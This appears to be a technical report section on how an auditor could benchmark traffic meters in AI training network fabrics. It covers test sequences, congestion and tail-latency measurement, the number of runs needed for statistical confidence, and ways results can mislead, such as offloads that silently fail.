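*Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes most of the tests an auditor would need. The draft covers only switches and cables, so the auditor has to extend it to include meters inside network cards. It also sets no pass marks. The prover and verifier would have to agree on a limit beforehand, such as the 1% slowdown in the earlier example. The draft rules out testing on production networks, where deliberate congestion could disrupt other jobs, so the auditor needs an isolated cluster.

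The sequence runs from simple traffic to real training:

1. Fix the baseline. With no meter installed, record the firmware, drivers, packet size, transport, congestion settings and location of each server. Repeat the later tests often enough to learn how much the results normally vary.
2. Test pairs of cards. Send RDMA writes of 64 bytes to 4 MB over 1, 4, 16 and 32 queue pairs, first in one direction and then in both. Repeat with maximum payloads of 1,024 and 4,096 bytes per packet.
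3. Run all-reduce and all-to-all with 1 MB to 4 GB of data, on 8 to 1,024 accelerators, at least 100 times for each combination.
4. Create congestion by having 2, 4, 8 and up to 64 cards send to one card at full speed. At the same time, send unrelated traffic between two other cards to find out whether it slows down.
5. Train a real model and compare the time per step.

The auditor repeats steps 2 to 5 with the meter in each of four modes: off, counting, classifying and limiting. A box in the cable may delay packets even when it is off, so the auditor also needs to compare the results from the off mode with the baseline from step 1. For the limiting test, the cap should be slightly higher than the job's traffic, because a lower cap is meant to slow the job. Lower caps belong in a separate test of the limiter's accuracy.

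Step 2 has 64 combinations of message size, queue pairs and direction. At the draft's minimum of 60 seconds each, one pass takes about an hour for each packet size and meter setting.

The draft's 32 queue pairs between two cards may be too few. *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026) reports that a card came close to its link rate with 16 to 256 queue pairs but slowed down beyond 512, when its connection records no longer fitted on the chip. Training a mixture-of-experts model can involve more than 10,000 queue pairs. A meter that keeps its own records on the card could cause this slowdown at a lower number. The auditor should measure throughput up to 10,000 queue pairs, with and without the meter, and compare how many it takes for throughput to start falling.

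In step 3, the collective library may choose between a ring and a tree algorithm while the job is running. If it chose differently with the meter on, the comparison would mix the meter's effect with the algorithm's. Calabria and colleagues require testers to trace which algorithm the library used.

Before training a real model, the auditor can run an artificial job that alternates between a fixed computing time and an all-reduce. Suppose each accelerator has a 400 Gb/s link and the all-reduce handles 1 GB. At full speed, the all-reduce takes about 40 milliseconds. If the meter reduces bandwidth by 5%, it takes about 42, and the effect on the whole step depends on the computing time:

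| Computing time per step | Step without meter | Slowdown from 5% less bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 50 ms | 4.2% |
| 100 ms | 140 ms | 1.5% |
| 500 ms | 540 ms | 0.4% |

The operator and the vendor should agree on the workload in advance, because an operator who wanted the meter to fail could choose the first row and a vendor who wanted it to pass could choose the last. Lu and colleagues found communication-to-computation ratios of 10% to 32% in four typical training jobs, so a job near 32% would be demanding but realistic.

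### What to record besides the average

One late card delays the whole collective, so the slowest messages matter more than the average. When 128 cards in a ring all send at once, 72% of rounds include at least one message slower than the 99th percentile. The 99.9th percentile matters too, but measuring it takes many more samples, because only ten in 10,000 messages are slower. Calabria and colleagues call for at least 10,000 samples in each of 20 runs, which gives 200 such messages in total.

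Pause frames show whether the meter is holding traffic back. The auditor should record both the number of pause frames and how long each port spent paused. The draft counts only the frames that start a pause, because some devices don't send a frame to end it.

Retransmissions can be frequent even when throughput looks good. NVIDIA's host-based networking guide reports a TCP test that reached 183 Gb/s over 16 connections while the senders retransmitted about 109,000 times in ten seconds. Losses on that scale would be much more damaging on standard RoCE. The retransmission count with the meter off provides a baseline for judging how many the meter adds.

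The auditor should also log when each rank starts and finishes each collective. If the same rank is slowest with the meter on and off, its server is probably the cause. If the slowest rank changes when the auditor moves a metering device, that device is the more likely cause.

A meter that misses traffic may appear fast because it is doing less work, so every speed test needs a check of the meter's accuracy. To test counting, the auditor could send a million writes of 1 MiB each over an otherwise idle link. With 4,096-byte payloads, the sending port should count 256 million data packets and 1.064 TB, including headers, plus any retransmissions. This takes about 21 seconds on a 400 Gb/s link. To test classifying, the auditor runs known training and inference jobs and counts the meter's classification errors. To test limiting, the auditor sends traffic above the cap and measures how far the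 actual rate differs from the agreed one.

Some faults take hours to appear. The draft includes a 24-hour test at 80% of the highest throughput the network has sustained, with readings every minute. This could expose a meter that never deletes records of closed connections and so gradually fills its memory.

### How many runs are enough

Step times vary from run to run even without a meter, so comparing one run of each kind can't reveal a small slowdown. If the standard deviation between runs is *σ* and the auditor wants to detect a slowdown of *δ*, the number of runs needed of each kind is

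*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of size *δ*. If runs vary by 1% and the slowdown is 0.5%, the formula gives 62.7, which rounds up to 63 runs with the meter and 63 without. Detecting a 0.25% slowdown would take 251 of each, as would detecting a 0.5% slowdown if runs varied by 2%. Calabria and colleagues mention 5% as an example of ordinary variation, and at that level detecting a 0.5% slowdown would take 1,568 of each.

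Alternating the meter within one run is much cheaper. Much of the variation between runs comes from conditions that last for the whole run, such as which servers the job received. If the auditor switches the meter on and off every 100 steps, both settings share those conditions. The number of on-off pairs needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*δ*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between neighbouring blocks. If *s* is 0.5%, the formula gives eight pairs, and a correction for the small sample raises this to ten. With six-second steps, each block lasts ten minutes and the test takes 3 hours 20 minutes. Running 126 separate ten-minute jobs would take 21 hours, plus the time to start each one.

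The order within each pair should be random, so that a gradual change such as rising temperature doesn't always favour the same setting. The auditor should discard the first few steps after each switch, while caches fill and sending rates settle. This method works only for functions that can start and stop without breaking connections. It can't measure the fixed delay of a box installed in the cable, because removing the box would interrupt the job. Ten pairs also wouldn't reliably catch a fault that occurs once a day.

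The auditor should calculate a 95% confidence interval for the slowdown and pass the meter only if the upper end is below the agreed limit. Finding no significant slowdown isn't enough, because a small or noisy test would usually miss a real one. If there are 63 runs with the meter and 63 without, and run times vary by 1%, the interval extends about 0.35 percentage points either side of the measured slowdown. A meter with a measured slowdown of 0.2% would then fail a limit of 0.5%, because the true slowdown could be 0.55%.

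Testing counting, classifying and limiting separately also makes at least one false alarm more likely. Keeping that overall risk at 5% requires 84 runs for each setting instead of 63.

### Results that mislead

A test that uses only large packets can miss a limit on packet rate. In NVIDIA's host-based networking test, the message rate stayed near 7.7 million a second for every message size from 4 bytes to 1 KB, so 64-byte writes carried only 4 Gb/s. A flat message rate like this is a sign of such a limit. The limit may come from the card or the test program rather than the meter, so the auditor has to check whether it changes when the meter is off.

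A test that sends traffic in only one direction can miss a shortage of memory bandwidth inside the card. If total throughput in both directions is barely higher than in one, the two directions are probably competing for a shared resource. Comparing the ratio of two-way to one-way throughput with the meter on and off shows whether the meter is responsible.

Almost any device looks harmless on an idle network, because queues are short and a delayed packet competes with little other traffic. Lu and colleagues compared two network cards by training models on 1,024 GPUs. When they placed communicating GPUs close together, training speed differed by an average of 0.72% between the cards. Random placement caused much more congestion, and the average difference rose to 6%, with a maximum of 14%. A meter could pass in the first arrangement and fail in the second, so the auditor should test both.

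Two servers are too few to show how delays build up. A ring all-reduce between two accelerators has only two steps in sequence, while one between 128 has 254. If the slowdown grows as the auditor adds accelerators, a result from two servers is weak evidence about a full cluster. The test cluster also needs a meter at every point where the real one would have one, because a single faulty meter could go unnoticed. Lu and colleagues dropped up to 3% of packets on one link of a network that spread each connection over 128 paths, and saw almost no effect on an all-reduce across 960 GPUs.

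A meter can also look faster in a test than it will be in use if its rule tables are nearly empty. The auditor should fill the tables to their planned size, send traffic that matches rules throughout them, and check whether latency or cache misses increase. Alibaba's experience suggests that the auditor should also change the order of the rules.

The hardest failure to spot is an offload that silently doesn't work. According to NVIDIA's documentation, RoCE can use IPsec only if the card handles all of it in hardware. In *IPSec RDMA using Bluefield-3*, a forum user who followed the setup instructions got very poor performance and could still see unencrypted RoCE packets. A second user describes the same problem in *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*. In *IPSec RDMA using ConnectX-6 DX*, another user's RoCE traffic also stayed unencrypted. A reply in that thread mentions a driver bug fixed in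 Linux 6.15, but it isn't clear that the bug caused that user's problem.

If a metering function falls back to software, processor use on the server or the DPU's Arm cores will rise with traffic, and packets that should stay in hardware may appear in a capture on those cores. If the function doesn't run at all, the job will train at full speed, so the meter will seem not to slow training. The first BlueField-3 user caught the problem by connecting a third computer to a switch port that copied the traffic. This showed what was leaving the card, regardless of what the card's software reported. An auditor can use the same setup to compare a meter's records with the packets on the cable.
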